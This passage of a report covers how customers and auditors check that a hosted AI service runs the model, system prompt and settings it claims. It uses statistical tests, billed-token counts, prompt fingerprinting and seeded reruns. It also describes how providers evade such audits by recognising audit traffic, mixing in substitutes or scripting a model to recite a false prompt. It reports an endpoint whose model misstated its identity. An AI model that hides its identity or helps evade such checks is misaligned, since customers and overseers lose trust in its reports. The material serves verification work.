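For example, an auditor might use two kinds of probe on a service with two permitted configurations. With reasoning on, the three p-values are 0.001, 0.4 and 0.6, so p_g is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003. With reasoning off, they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.01, so p_g is 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Both values of p_g are below 0.05, so the service fails. If the 0.01 had been 0.04, p_g with reasoning off would have been 0.12, and the service would have passed because the results would have been consistent with the real model running with reasoning off.

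This rule limits false accusations however different the configurations are. Suppose an honest provider has reasoning switched off. In that configuration, each of the three p-values has at most a 1.67% chance of falling below 0.0167, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%. Rejecting the claim requires ruling out every configuration, including the true one, so the auditor wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time.

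The order of the steps matters for catching cheats. A more obvious but looser rule would match each kind of evidence separately to whichever configuration fits it best. A substitute model could then pass because its task behaviour resembled the real model with reasoning on and its probe answers resembled the real model with reasoning off, although no honest service could produce both. When *CertClaim* tested a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B served in a permitted configuration, its rule caught the copy every time, while the looser rule caught it only two-thirds of the time.

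The guarantee assumes that an honest provider uses one configuration for the whole audit. It therefore does not cover a service that openly switches models partway through, as Anthropic's does when a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.

### Why more data makes a fixed comparison worse

A larger sample makes a test better at detecting differences, including the real difference between the reference and an honest provider that uses another permitted configuration. It therefore doesn't make the test fairer, although auditors usually expect it to.

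A model might pick "heads" 50% of the time in the reference configuration and 55% with the provider's harmless system prompt. With 100 answers, this gap is about one standard error, so the provider will usually pass. With 10,000 answers, the same gap is ten standard errors, and the provider will almost certainly fail.

*CertClaim* proves in general that a test that becomes certain to detect a given difference as the data grow also becomes certain to accuse an honest provider whose configuration causes that difference. In its experiments with open-weight models, judging the agents' behaviour against one fixed configuration led to false accusations against 23.7% of honest services after one batch of tasks and 37.0% after four. Judging the same evidence against the whole list of configurations led to false accusations at most 3.9% of the time.

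A tolerance may be a simpler remedy, but it would have to be very wide. For Qwen3.5-27B, three permitted configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three substitutes did. The substitutes were a 4-bit copy, a copy with slightly edited weights, and a copy whose refusals had been removed. A tolerance just wide enough for every honest configuration accepted all three substitutes and caught only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

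### How well the list works

*CertClaim* tested its method on eight claimed models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in 18 combinations of model, agent software and task set. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen substitute is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *CertClaim*'s method averaged 0.992, while none of six older methods exceeded 0.77. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest services, it detected 97% of substitutes on average.

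*CertClaim*'s researchers called a method valid in a combination if its rate of false accusations was statistically compatible with 5% or less. By this standard, their method was valid in all 18 combinations, Model Equality Testing in one, and the tool-choice test in none. Even in the default configuration, the tool-choice test flagged 20% of honest services as dishonest. This is surprising, because it had passed all 36 open-weight models when Wang and colleagues compared each with itself. Part of the reason may be that *CertClaim*'s researchers had to rebuild the test from its published description. They suspect that the test doesn't allow for variation between sessions, which seems plausible because the 36 comparisons used two halves of one collection of answers.

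The tests were weakest at detecting merged models. A merge takes a weighted average of two models' weights, (1 − λ)θ + λθ′, so a small λ leaves the model almost unchanged. The average AUC was 0.877 against merges, compared with 0.998 against quantized copies and 1.000 against other models. The misses were mostly merges of Devstral Small, a coding model, with its own predecessor at λ of 0.25 or less. These merges changed the agent less than the permitted configurations did. Increasing one kind of probe from 400 prompts to 1,600 raised detection of a 6-bit copy of Devstral from 8.3% to 91.7%, but detection of these merges never rose above 8.3%.

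*CertClaim* also proves that no cleverer analysis of the same data could do much better. For any test that keeps false accusations at or below α in every permitted configuration,

P(detect) ≤ α + min over g of TV(S, M_g)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the substitute S and the real model in configuration g give to any possible outcome of the audit. If this distance is 0.03 for some permitted configuration and α is 0.05, the best possible test catches the substitute 8% of the time. Every configuration added to the list can only lower the limit. If the pump maker drafted the list, it would have a reason to make it long.

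An undetected merge probably does little harm in the ordinary case, since a model that behaves almost identically on the audited tasks gives the customer almost the same service. But the bound covers only those tasks. The hospital cares about what the agent does when it could profit from withdrawing an accepted offer, and two models could agree on a thousand coding problems and still behave differently in that situation.

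### Providers that expect an audit

A provider that recognises the auditor's requests can send only those to the real model and pass every test. Miao and colleagues leave this problem open. Zhu and colleagues designed the rank test partly to avoid it by never sending the same prompt twice, but a provider could still recognise a set of unusual questions.

*CertClaim* tested how recognisable audits are by giving a simple text classifier ten leaked audits and having it pick out new ones. When the coding tasks were synthetic, the classifier flagged at least 99.6% of audits and only 1% of ordinary requests. When the tasks were real bug reports from the same software projects that other customers were working on, it flagged at most 1.1% of audits, about what random flagging would achieve, and even 300 leaked audits helped very little. So an audit can be hard to recognise if it consists of the work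 the service normally does. For the pump maker's agent, this would mean staging purchases that look like real orders.

The short probes are harder to hide from the provider because they don't look like an agent's work. When a simulated provider answered half of one type of probe with the real Qwen3.5-27B, detection of the model's 4-bit copy fell to 15%. Substitutes that also behaved differently on the coding tasks, such as the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, still failed every time.

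A provider can also train a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on the tool choices that Qwen2.5 7B made in 48 tasks. The small model then passed the test on those 48 tasks but failed on 12 it had never seen (p = 0.013). Explaining how the real model chooses in a substitute's system prompt, with examples, didn't help it pass. An auditor can therefore keep some tasks private and replace them regularly, which is easy because any ordinary request with interchangeable tools will do. A provider with access to the real model could still forward anything that looked like a test to that model, so secrecy helps only if the private tasks look like ordinary work.

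### Serving the real model some of the time

A provider doesn't need to recognise audits if it randomly mixes the real model's answers with those of a substitute. Cai and colleagues found in 2025 that Model Equality Testing did little better than chance when the provider substituted 20% of the answers.

The tool-choice test is even less sensitive. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with its cheaper version GPT-4o-mini, the test detected the mixture when 60% of the answers came from the substitute but missed it at 50%. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, the substitute's share had to reach 70%. A reseller that cheats on half of its requests still saves nearly half of what full substitution would save, so Wang and colleagues seem too optimistic when they conclude that evading the test requires serving the genuine model so often that it limits the benefit of cheating.

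*CertClaim*'s combination of evidence does much better. When the provider substituted half of its traffic, one batch of tasks caught 88.3% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and four batches caught them all. When it substituted about a quarter, one batch caught at least 70.8% and four caught at least 86.7%. Detecting half that share would take about four times as many batches, as with IRIS on similar models.

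An auditor who already knows what each candidate model's answers look like can also estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute. Miao and colleagues treat each answer as coming from the claimed model with probability 1 − π and from a substitute with probability π, then look for the substitute and the value of π that best fit the counts. In simulations with half of the requests substituted, the typical error was about six percentage points with 250 requests and below two with 2,500. The method assumes that the provider substitutes at random, at a constant rate, and treats audit requests like any others.

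No test of this kind can reliably detect rare substitution, however good its evidence, because an audit may contain no substituted calls. *CertClaim* shows that if a provider substitutes each call independently with probability ε, an audit of N calls has a detection rate of at most α + 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For a substitute that handles one call in a thousand, an audit of 100 calls with α = 0.05 has a limit of 0.05 + 0.095, or about 14.5%. A reseller would gain little from substituting so rarely, but a single substituted reply that accepted or withdrew an offer could matter a great deal to the hospital.

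### Are software audits unreliable?

In the revised version of their paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend trusted hardware instead. Part of their evidence is that classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copy were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. They also considered services that return each token's probability along with the text. These probabilities are more informative than the text alone, but ordinary differences in hardware and software also change them and can hide a substitution.

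Later results overturn part of this judgement. When a provider serves everyone an entirely different model, cheap tests now detect it almost every time if the settings match. Wang and colleagues used three tests, and each one distinguished all 630 pairs of their 36 open-weight models. Tests can now usually detect 4-bit quantization, which seemed nearly undetectable in 2025. Copies quantized to 8 bits still pass most tests, and *CertClaim* counts official 8-bit copies as permitted.

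The tests are still unreliable when a provider changes the weights slightly, only rarely substitutes another model, or recognises the auditor. The limits on detecting merged models and rare substitution are mathematical, so better software won't remove them.

The newest figures also warrant caution. The rank test beat Model Equality Testing in its designers' experiments, but it wrongly flagged honest models in 8 of the 15 cases that Wang and colleagues tried. Their own test did best in those cases, but it failed the standard for validity in all 18 of *CertClaim*'s combinations. *CertClaim*'s 0.992 also comes from its designers' experiments. Its limit on false positives has a proof, which the earlier tests lacked for changed configurations, but its detection rates may well drop when somebody else chooses the substitutes.

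Customers can reasonably use these tests to avoid bad resellers, but a failed test alone is weak grounds for accusing a company of fraud. A pass also provides little information about any particular reply.

### Closed models at their own developer

An auditor can check even a developer's own service if the developer publishes the weights, as DeepSeek does.

For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service, which is good enough to check a reseller. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models directly from OpenAI, and all nine passed.

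If the suspect is OpenAI itself, the auditor would be comparing OpenAI's service with itself, so OpenAI would pass whatever it ran. *CertClaim* in effect builds this limitation into its definition, since for closed models the claim refers to whatever the developer's endpoint serves. Wang and colleagues state that their test doesn't apply to a closed model without a trusted reference.

An auditor can still watch the service for changes. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes two methods that are cheap enough to run continuously because they send very short prompts and request only one token of output. One of them, for services that return token probabilities, is extremely sensitive. This monitoring could miss a change confined to topics the prompts don't touch, such as the weaker answers on AI development that Anthropic planned for Fable 5. *Did You Get the Reasoning You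 Paid For?* (2026) proposes an audit of reasoning effort that needs no reference, but effort is only one of the settings and doesn't identify the weights.

Other proposals get round the missing reference with the developer's help. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, have an auditor examine the model before it goes into service. The auditor picks a secret set of words for each model and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its reasoning summary, the short account of its thinking that some services show to users. Later, anyone with the secret key can count the words in a published summary. If a summary of T tokens contains C of them, the score is

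Z = (C − μ(T)) / σ(T)

where μ(T) and σ(T) are the average and the spread of that count in genuine summaries of the same length. A score that is too low suggests that another model wrote the summary. The check covers only the summary, though. A developer could have the named model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer, and the score would look normal.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) aims to check the computation itself while keeping the weights and architecture hidden from everyone but the provider. The provider must participate, and the method assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests.

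## Checking a disclosed system prompt against the deployed one

Even if the pump maker runs the model it names, the hospital doesn't know whether the disclosed prompt is in use, whether anyone has added to it, or whether it has changed since it was disclosed.

### Counting billed tokens

Providers charge for each token the model reads, so added text usually shows up on the bill. To find it, an auditor works out how many tokens a request should contain and subtracts that from the number billed:

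added tokens = billed input tokens − expected input tokens

The expected token count includes the markers that the chat template inserts. For an open-weight model, the auditor can calculate it with the developer's template and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The auditor can also send the same message to several hosts of the model and use the most common count.

Suppose the disclosed prompt and the conversation so far should total 2,400 tokens, but the provider bills for 2,410. The model's input had ten extra tokens, about enough for "offers above $2 million are not binding". But the count wouldn't reveal an edit of the same length. Changing "never withdraw an offer" to "always withdraw an offer" would probably leave it at 2,400. The provider also sends the bill to the pump maker, so the hospital would have to trust the pump maker's copy.

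Wang and colleagues counted tokens at 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter and found that 44% deviated from the model's official template. These deviations aren't all evidence of hidden prompts, since some endpoints can report fewer tokens than expected or a number that varies from call to call. Only nine endpoints reported the same number of extra tokens on every message. The surplus was 25 tokens for Llama 3.2 3B, 12 for Mixtral 8x22B, 7 for Gemma 3n, 6 for Hunyuan A13B and one for each of the other five. One token is too short for an instruction, although even a single added space can make a genuine model fail a sensitive test.

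Parikh found much larger additions when asking models "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter without a system prompt:

| Model | Input tokens billed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

For a four-word question, GPT-4o's token count was 12 and Grok 4.7's was 1,247. Tokenizers differ, so GPT-4o's count is only a rough baseline, but no ordinary tokenizer turns four words into 1,247 tokens. The difference was 1,235 tokens on every message Parikh sent. From the second call on, 1,152 of Grok's tokens came from a cache, which reuses the model's earlier work only if the new input begins with the same text. So Grok's input began with the same long text each time, probably about 900 words of it.

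Parikh couldn't see what the prefix contained or tell whether OpenRouter or Grok's developer, xAI, had added it. xAI seems more likely to have added it. *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's assessment of AI companies, lists prefixes for API customers' Grok models among the prompts that xAI publishes. If xAI has published one for Grok 4.7, an auditor could check whether it is about 1,235 tokens long.

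Some added information doesn't appear on the bill. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 each gave the correct date twice, although each was billed for 11 tokens. Muse Spark 1.3, from another developer, also gave the correct date and was billed for 12. The newer GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models were billed for 11 tokens but didn't give the correct date. A model can't determine the date unless its input supplies it, so the five models that gave it may have received it as unbilled text or through some other channel. Billing therefore gives only a lower bound on what someone has added. A surplus is good evidence of an addition, but a normal bill can't rule one out.

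### The four endpoints that didn't match

In Parikh's October audit of OpenRouter, 95 endpoints could be compared with other hosts of the same model, and 19 of them had higher token counts than those hosts. Fifteen of the 19 still matched the claimed model on their one-word answers, so most hosts that add text seem to be serving the right weights. The other four were the only mismatches in the audit.

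Extra tokens can come from an added prefix or from a different model's tokenizer. To tell which, Parikh sent messages of different lengths. A prefix adds the same number of tokens to every message, while a different tokenizer splits the text itself differently, so the number of extra tokens varies by message.

The clearest case was an endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Parikh sent it three messages, asking in turn for the date, any instructions it had received, and its name and maker. The endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, while other hosts of Maverick billed 15, 40 and 21 for the same messages. A fixed prefix can't explain the differences of 5, 3 and 3, because it would add the same number of tokens to each message. Hosts of Google's Gemma 4 31B billed the same 20, 43 and 24 tokens as the endpoint.

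The endpoint's one-word answers were also closest to Gemma 4's, with Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates, and it identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The fingerprint might have picked the wrong substitute, and a model's account of itself is weak evidence, but neither problem explains why the token counts match Gemma's on all three messages. Parikh concluded that the endpoint served Gemma 4, and it's hard to see another explanation.

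Parikh reported the findings to the provider and OpenRouter on October 14. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter found Parikh's requests in its records and reproduced the counts the next day. By October 20, the endpoint was gone from the marketplace. Ordinary customers had probably been using the endpoint without knowing, because on the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests that Parikh sent without choosing a host came back with its token counts.

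The other three cases are less clear.

| Claimed model | Nearest known model in three runs | Extra tokens | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B each time | 3 to 5 | Another model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 each time | 19, or 1 if the caller sends a system prompt | Probably reasoning switched off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 twice, Mixtral 8x22B once | 12 | Unresolved |
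| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Grok 4.5 twice, Qwen 3.8 27B once | 79 | Unresolved |

The Kimi endpoint answered without reasoning, while the other hosts' copies reasoned on every call. When Parikh switched reasoning off at those hosts, the three that gave usable answers also looked like Kimi K2, the older model. So the endpoint could be a genuine copy of K2.5 with reasoning off, although one-word answers aren't enough to distinguish that from K2. The endpoint's 19 extra tokens were apparently a default system prompt, since nearly all of them disappeared when Parikh sent a system prompt.

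Mistral developed the model and runs the Mistral endpoint. It may be serving a newer release under the old name, or the old weights with a 12-token prefix. The token counts don't help distinguish these possibilities because the two releases share a tokenizer and a template.

The DeepSeek endpoint's token counts fit DeepSeek's tokenizer plus a fixed prefix of 79 tokens. Two other hosts had the same 79-token surplus and matched the claimed model. But this endpoint used 2,100 to 3,800 reasoning tokens on simple questions, while one of the other two hosts used at most 485. Its reasoning text included the instruction "You are a large language model, trained by Google" and a discussion of whether it could call itself Gemma, but its replies named DeepSeek. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests that the endpoint wasn't running DeepSeek's weights, but doesn't show which model it was running.

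### Testing whether a particular prompt is in use

When an operator discloses its system prompt and a model that is available to the auditor, the auditor can run the model with that prompt and use its answers as the reference in an equality test. If the operator's agent answers like this reference, its weights, prompt and settings are all probably close to the disclosed ones. If the test fails, the cause could be any of the three.

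Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, test the prompt in a way that can also work when the model is different. They have in mind a company that suspects a rival of copying its prompt. The company asks its own product 25 questions, three times each, and does the same with the rival's. A small language model turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, the company averages its own three lists to get μ and the rival's to get μ\*. It also averages answers written under an unrelated prompt on the same subject, μᵤ. The score is

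δ = cos(μ, μ\*) − cos(μ, μᵤ)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The subtraction is necessary because any two answers to the same question resemble each other. A positive δ means that the rival's answers are closer to the company's than the unrelated prompt's answers are.

Chen and colleagues collected 288,000 answers from four models on eight sets of questions, using paraphrased copies as the stolen prompts. The average AUC was 0.876 when the copy ran on the same model as the original and 0.725 when it ran on a different one. The prompt mattered least for general-knowledge questions, where it explained 1.7% of the variation in the answers, compared with 42.9% for mathematics problems.

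A single question is weak evidence, so Chen and colleagues report a copy if δ is positive on more than half of the questions. For a copied prompt, δ was positive 78.6% of the time on average, so applying this rule to 25 independent questions would catch more than 99.9% of copies. But the rule would also report a copy about half the time when the rival's prompt is unrelated, because δ should then average about 0 and each question would have a roughly even chance of being positive. Requiring 18 positive results out of 25 would cut false matches to about 2% and catch about 85% of copies. Even these figures are optimistic, because answers to similar questions aren't independent. Chen and colleagues also used only one unrelated prompt for each set of questions, so they didn't test how often a second one would be reported as a copy.

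The method is designed to ignore exact wording. When GPT-4o-mini fully reworded the prompts but kept their function, the AUC never fell below 0.889. That suits the owner of a stolen prompt, but the hospital needs to detect changes to single lines. A copy of the pump maker's prompt with an added exception for large orders would probably match the original. Yet on a task with short answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to guessing. The same sentence made almost no difference on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions.

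*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan et al., 2026) tests a way to tell configurations apart, so that a regulator can recognise a version it has already assessed. The method asks a model for a random sequence built from two words, such as "car" and "sun", and measures how the result departs from true randomness. Given 32 sequences, a classifier identified the correct configuration 77% of the time, out of 237 configurations of 25 models. It almost always got the model right, and most of its errors were about the system prompt or the precision of the weights. It recognised a harmful system prompt 86% of the time, but it recognised prompts that gave the model conservative or liberal political views only 57% and 55% of the time, respectively.

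The method did much worse on configurations that were new to it, and the hospital would be dealing with one of these if the pump maker had edited its prompt without saying so. When a tenth of the configurations were new, the method flagged 41% of them, and 77% of its alarms were false. For nine in ten of the new samples, the closest known configuration differed in only one respect, such as the prompt.

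The smallest difference between system prompts in these studies is one sentence. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, gave 100 configurations of one Mistral model different system prompts. Half of the prompts included a sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. A classifier trained on 80 labelled configurations sorted the remaining 20 better than chance. Questions asking for recommendations worked best, but even factual questions helped a little.

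They also derived a limit on how often such a test should fail. For a single difference between the prompts, the chance that the answers don't allow better-than-chance classification is at most

ρᵐ + γ(n)

Here ρ is the share of possible questions that carry no information about the difference, m is the number of questions, and γ(n) shrinks as the number of labelled examples, n, grows. If 70% of questions are uninformative, the chance that ten random questions are all uninformative is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If only one question in a thousand touches on offers above $2 million, the chance that none of 100 random questions does is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. In practice, few questions carry no information at all, but most would carry very little.

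The hospital could choose questions about large orders and build its own labelled examples, half with a line that makes offers on such orders non-binding. But it would have to guess what the hidden line was about.

### Noticing that a prompt has changed

Detecting a change is easier because the auditor doesn't need to know what the prompt contained. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for inputs for which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost the same probability. To find them, they send many short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They later resend these inputs and compare the answers.

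Near-ties are sensitive because of how temperature works. If the model's raw score for one token exceeds the other's by Δ, its probability at temperature τ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/τ))

with only these two tokens in play. In an exact tie, Δ is 0 and each token comes up half of the time. Suppose a small edit somewhere raises Δ to 0.01. At temperature 1, p rises from 0.5 to 0.5025, and nobody would notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 0.99995, and the second token practically disappears.

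Since every token in the input can affect these scores, a new line about $2 million might break a tie even if the test question has nothing to do with money. New weights or different chips could do the same, and the test can't identify the cause. Researchers who monitor live services face the same difficulty. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints for over four months. The researchers flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average, and they still had to ask providers whether anything had changed.

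The hospital couldn't easily use near-ties on the pump maker's agent, because it can't set the temperature and the agent's input includes other text that varies. Even a steady result wouldn't rule out that the pump maker had been running a different prompt from the start.

### Asking the model to quote its prompt

A simpler approach is to ask the model for its system prompt. Chen and colleagues cite research in which specially written questions extracted the prompts of commercial systems more than 80% of the time. But an auditor who doesn't know the real prompt can't easily tell an accurate quotation from an invented one. Models invent instructions, as Parikh warns, and they also invent other details about their situation. For example, the Mistral endpoint gave made-up dates from 2024 and 2025.

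A prompt can also forbid the model to reveal it, and outsiders may misread the result. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt. The model refused and agreed that its instructions told it to refuse. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison first reported this as deliberate secrecy, then added two corrections. The website might have failed to display the prompt because of the formatting tags in it. Another user did get the model to produce a prompt, but the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search. So neither the refusal nor the prompt the other user obtained was clear evidence of Grok 4 Heavy's instructions.

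Sometimes the company confirms what users find. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt contained the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line was genuine and said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

Without confirmation that the text a model gives is its real system prompt, the auditor can ask for it again in new conversations. If the model gives the same long text word for word each time, it's probably copying rather than inventing. The auditor can also count the text's tokens and compare the total with the number of input tokens billed beyond those the auditor sent.

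None of this protects against an operator who tells the model to recite a false prompt. The pump maker could write "if anyone asks for your instructions, give them the following text" and paste in the version it showed the hospital. A quotation that matches the disclosed prompt is therefore weak evidence that the disclosed prompt is the one running. A quotation that contradicts the disclosed prompt deserves more attention because the pump maker has no reason to plant an incriminating line, although the model might have made it up.

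### Published prompts and what they leave out

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI publishes those for Grok. The Future of Life Institute found in November 2025 that Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Even the published prompts cover only part of the model's input.

Anthropic's *System prompts* page says that, for current models, it gives only one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. It also says that other chats use versions Anthropic doesn't publish, and that the prompts don't apply to companies that use Claude through the API. Willison points out that the published text also omits the descriptions of the tools the model can use, which can shape an agent's behaviour as much as its other instructions.

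The published prompt for Fable 5.1, for example, no longer mentions a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, although the Fable 5 prompt did. Willison (2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*) asked the model about the tool, and it described detailed rules for using it, which it said came from blocks of text added after the core prompt depending on which features are on. This is the model's own account, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. Willison also noticed that the published text contains a placeholder for the current date and time, so the text the model reads keeps changing even when nobody edits the prompt. An auditor comparing digests would have to allow for that.

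Scandals exposed the gaps at xAI. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. The German technology site heise examined the published versions and reported in *Manipulation of the system prompt* that it found no evidence of the manipulation. xAI may simply have published the corrected text, in which case outsiders still had to rely on the company's account of what had gone wrong.

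Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, which blamed three lines of instructions, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this text had never appeared in the published history. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI traced the problem to an update in other code that feeds into Grok, and said it had removed the outdated code responsible. Willison also suspected a simpler weakness, since xAI updated its public repository by hand. Under either explanation, the public copy didn't show the instructions Grok was using when it posted the messages.

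A version history does show exactly which words a company says it changed. After the July incident, Willison (2025) could follow xAI's corrections line by line. One correction told Grok not to search the web when users asked about its identity or preferences, and xAI later added the words "even when asked". A public history also lets outsiders check later statements against it. Willison could spot the missing line only because xAI had published its earlier prompts.

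But the history only records what someone put in a file, and even its dates may be unreliable. Git, the most common software for tracking versions, lets users set the date of each entry, so the pump maker could easily backdate a prompt. In Willison's public Git collection of Anthropic's prompts, for example, each entry has the date of the original prompt, sometimes long before the collection existed.

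The hospital can avoid that problem by saving its own copy of the prompt on the day it receives it. In a dispute, the hospital can then show what the pump maker claimed to be running. To show what the model actually received, it would need a record made where the input reaches the model, such as a digest of the prompt signed by the provider's hardware.

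## Recomputing or proving the inference

An outsider who has the weights of `deepseek-flash`, the disclosed prompt and the rest of the conversation can run the model again, but because of random sampling and rounding, the output usually won't match the pump maker's reply exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that reproduces the randomness and allows for the rounding.

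### Rerunning the model with the same random numbers

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, and anyone who starts from the same seed gets the same numbers. Most serving programs choose a token by adding a random amount to every token's score and taking the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the random amount, which the program draws from the Gumbel distribution. Using this distribution means the program picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it.

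For this check, which Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, the verifier doesn't write a new reply. It runs the claimed model once over the input followed by the provider's finished reply. That gives the scores at every position at once, often three to five times faster than generating the text. The verifier then adds the random amounts from the seed and finds the token t̂ that it would have chosen at each position. If the provider's token t\* is different, the verifier records the gap between their totals:

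δ = z(t̂) − z(t\*)

Suppose the pump maker's agent chooses between "confirm" and "withdraw". The rerun gives them scores of 4.0 and 1.0, and the seed adds 0.2 and 1.1, so the totals are 4.2 and 2.1. δ is 0 if the agent wrote "confirm" and 2.1 if it wrote "withdraw". Rounding can only swap tokens whose totals are nearly equal, so a mismatch caused by rounding might give a δ of 0.01.

The verifier caps each δ so that a single outlier can't decide the result, averages over many tokens, and fails the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it runs the claimed model on trusted machines and measures how large the average gets from rounding alone.

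Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens of output for each configuration. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the verifier's choices exactly. At a false accusation rate of 1%, about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost every time. Detecting an 8-bit cache, which stores the model's working memory of the conversation less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The tests that compare answers statistically mostly miss such small changes.

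Verification works best when the verifier uses the same chips and software as the provider. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several kinds of chip as honest for Qwen3-30B-A3B, they could no longer reliably use the averaged score to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Honest runs of another serving program produced gaps about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, and they excluded that program from the main results. The verifier therefore still has to decide which configurations the claim permits.

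Without the seed, a verifier can only measure how improbable the tokens are on average. This method needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect some changes, such as quantization, and a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. At temperature 0, the seed doesn't matter, so customers can already check open-weight models at many hosts. But a dishonest host could serve the real model only at temperature 0, a setting that few ordinary customers use.

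### What happens if the prompt has a hidden line

Karvonen and colleagues changed the precision, temperature, seed and sampling code in their experiments, but not the prompt. The method should detect a changed prompt too, because the verifier reruns the model on the input the operator disclosed.

Suppose the pump maker's real input contains the extra line "offers above $2 million are not binding". The hospital asks for a firm commitment on a $3 million order, and the agent answers "We can't commit to that." Without the extra line, the model might have given "Yes" a 99% chance of being the first word. Only about one seed in a hundred would have produced anything else, so the rerun will probably show a δ at "We" too large for rounding to explain.

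An average over 300 tokens could hide that single gap. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulated bug that affected one token in a hundred. Scores that gave more weight to rare large gaps detected it much better. A verifier looking for hidden instructions should probably use such a score.

On a $50,000 order, the extra line would hardly change the model's scores, so the reply would pass. A pass means the disclosed prompt and model would have produced this reply, or something very close to it, with this seed. Any hidden line therefore made little or no difference to the reply the hospital received, but it could still affect the next one.

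The pump maker also shouldn't be free to choose the seed. If the real model with the real prompt would withdraw an accepted offer 5% of the time, a pump maker that tried 20 seeds would get at least one withdrawal 64% of the time. It could send that reply along with its seed, and the rerun would match. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the seed from a number that the provider's client supplies. Here the client is the pump maker, so the number would have to come from the hospital.

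### What the verifier has to see

The verifier needs the weights, the provider's sampling code, the seed and the complete input, including any documents and tool results. If the model reasons before it answers, the verifier also needs that hidden reasoning, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. The pump maker would probably not want the hospital to see reasoning that mentions the maker's lowest acceptable price.

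For an open-weight model, the two companies could give this material to an auditor they both trust. If the pump maker had saved the seed and the input, the auditor wouldn't need the provider's help. For a closed model, the auditor also needs the weights, so it has to be the developer or somebody the developer trusts with them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that customers can't use their methods on closed models. Solberg notes that even if several parties rerun the model and a referee settles disputes, at least one honest party must have the weights.

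Such checks could also help developers find bugs in their own systems. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and degraded answers for weeks before anyone found it.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. These contain far more information than the chosen token, so a provider can send a compressed version of them as a fingerprint. The verifier reruns the model on the same text and compares its activations with the fingerprint.

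*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses a locality-sensitive hash to verify inference. Similar activations give similar hashes, so rounding has little effect, whereas changing a single bit would completely change an ordinary digest. The method records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer.

Karvonen and colleagues' alternative, Activation-DiFR, multiplies the list of activations, a, by a random matrix P. The result has only a few numbers, perhaps eight instead of 4,096 or more. The verifier computes its own list, â, and measures the distance

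d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

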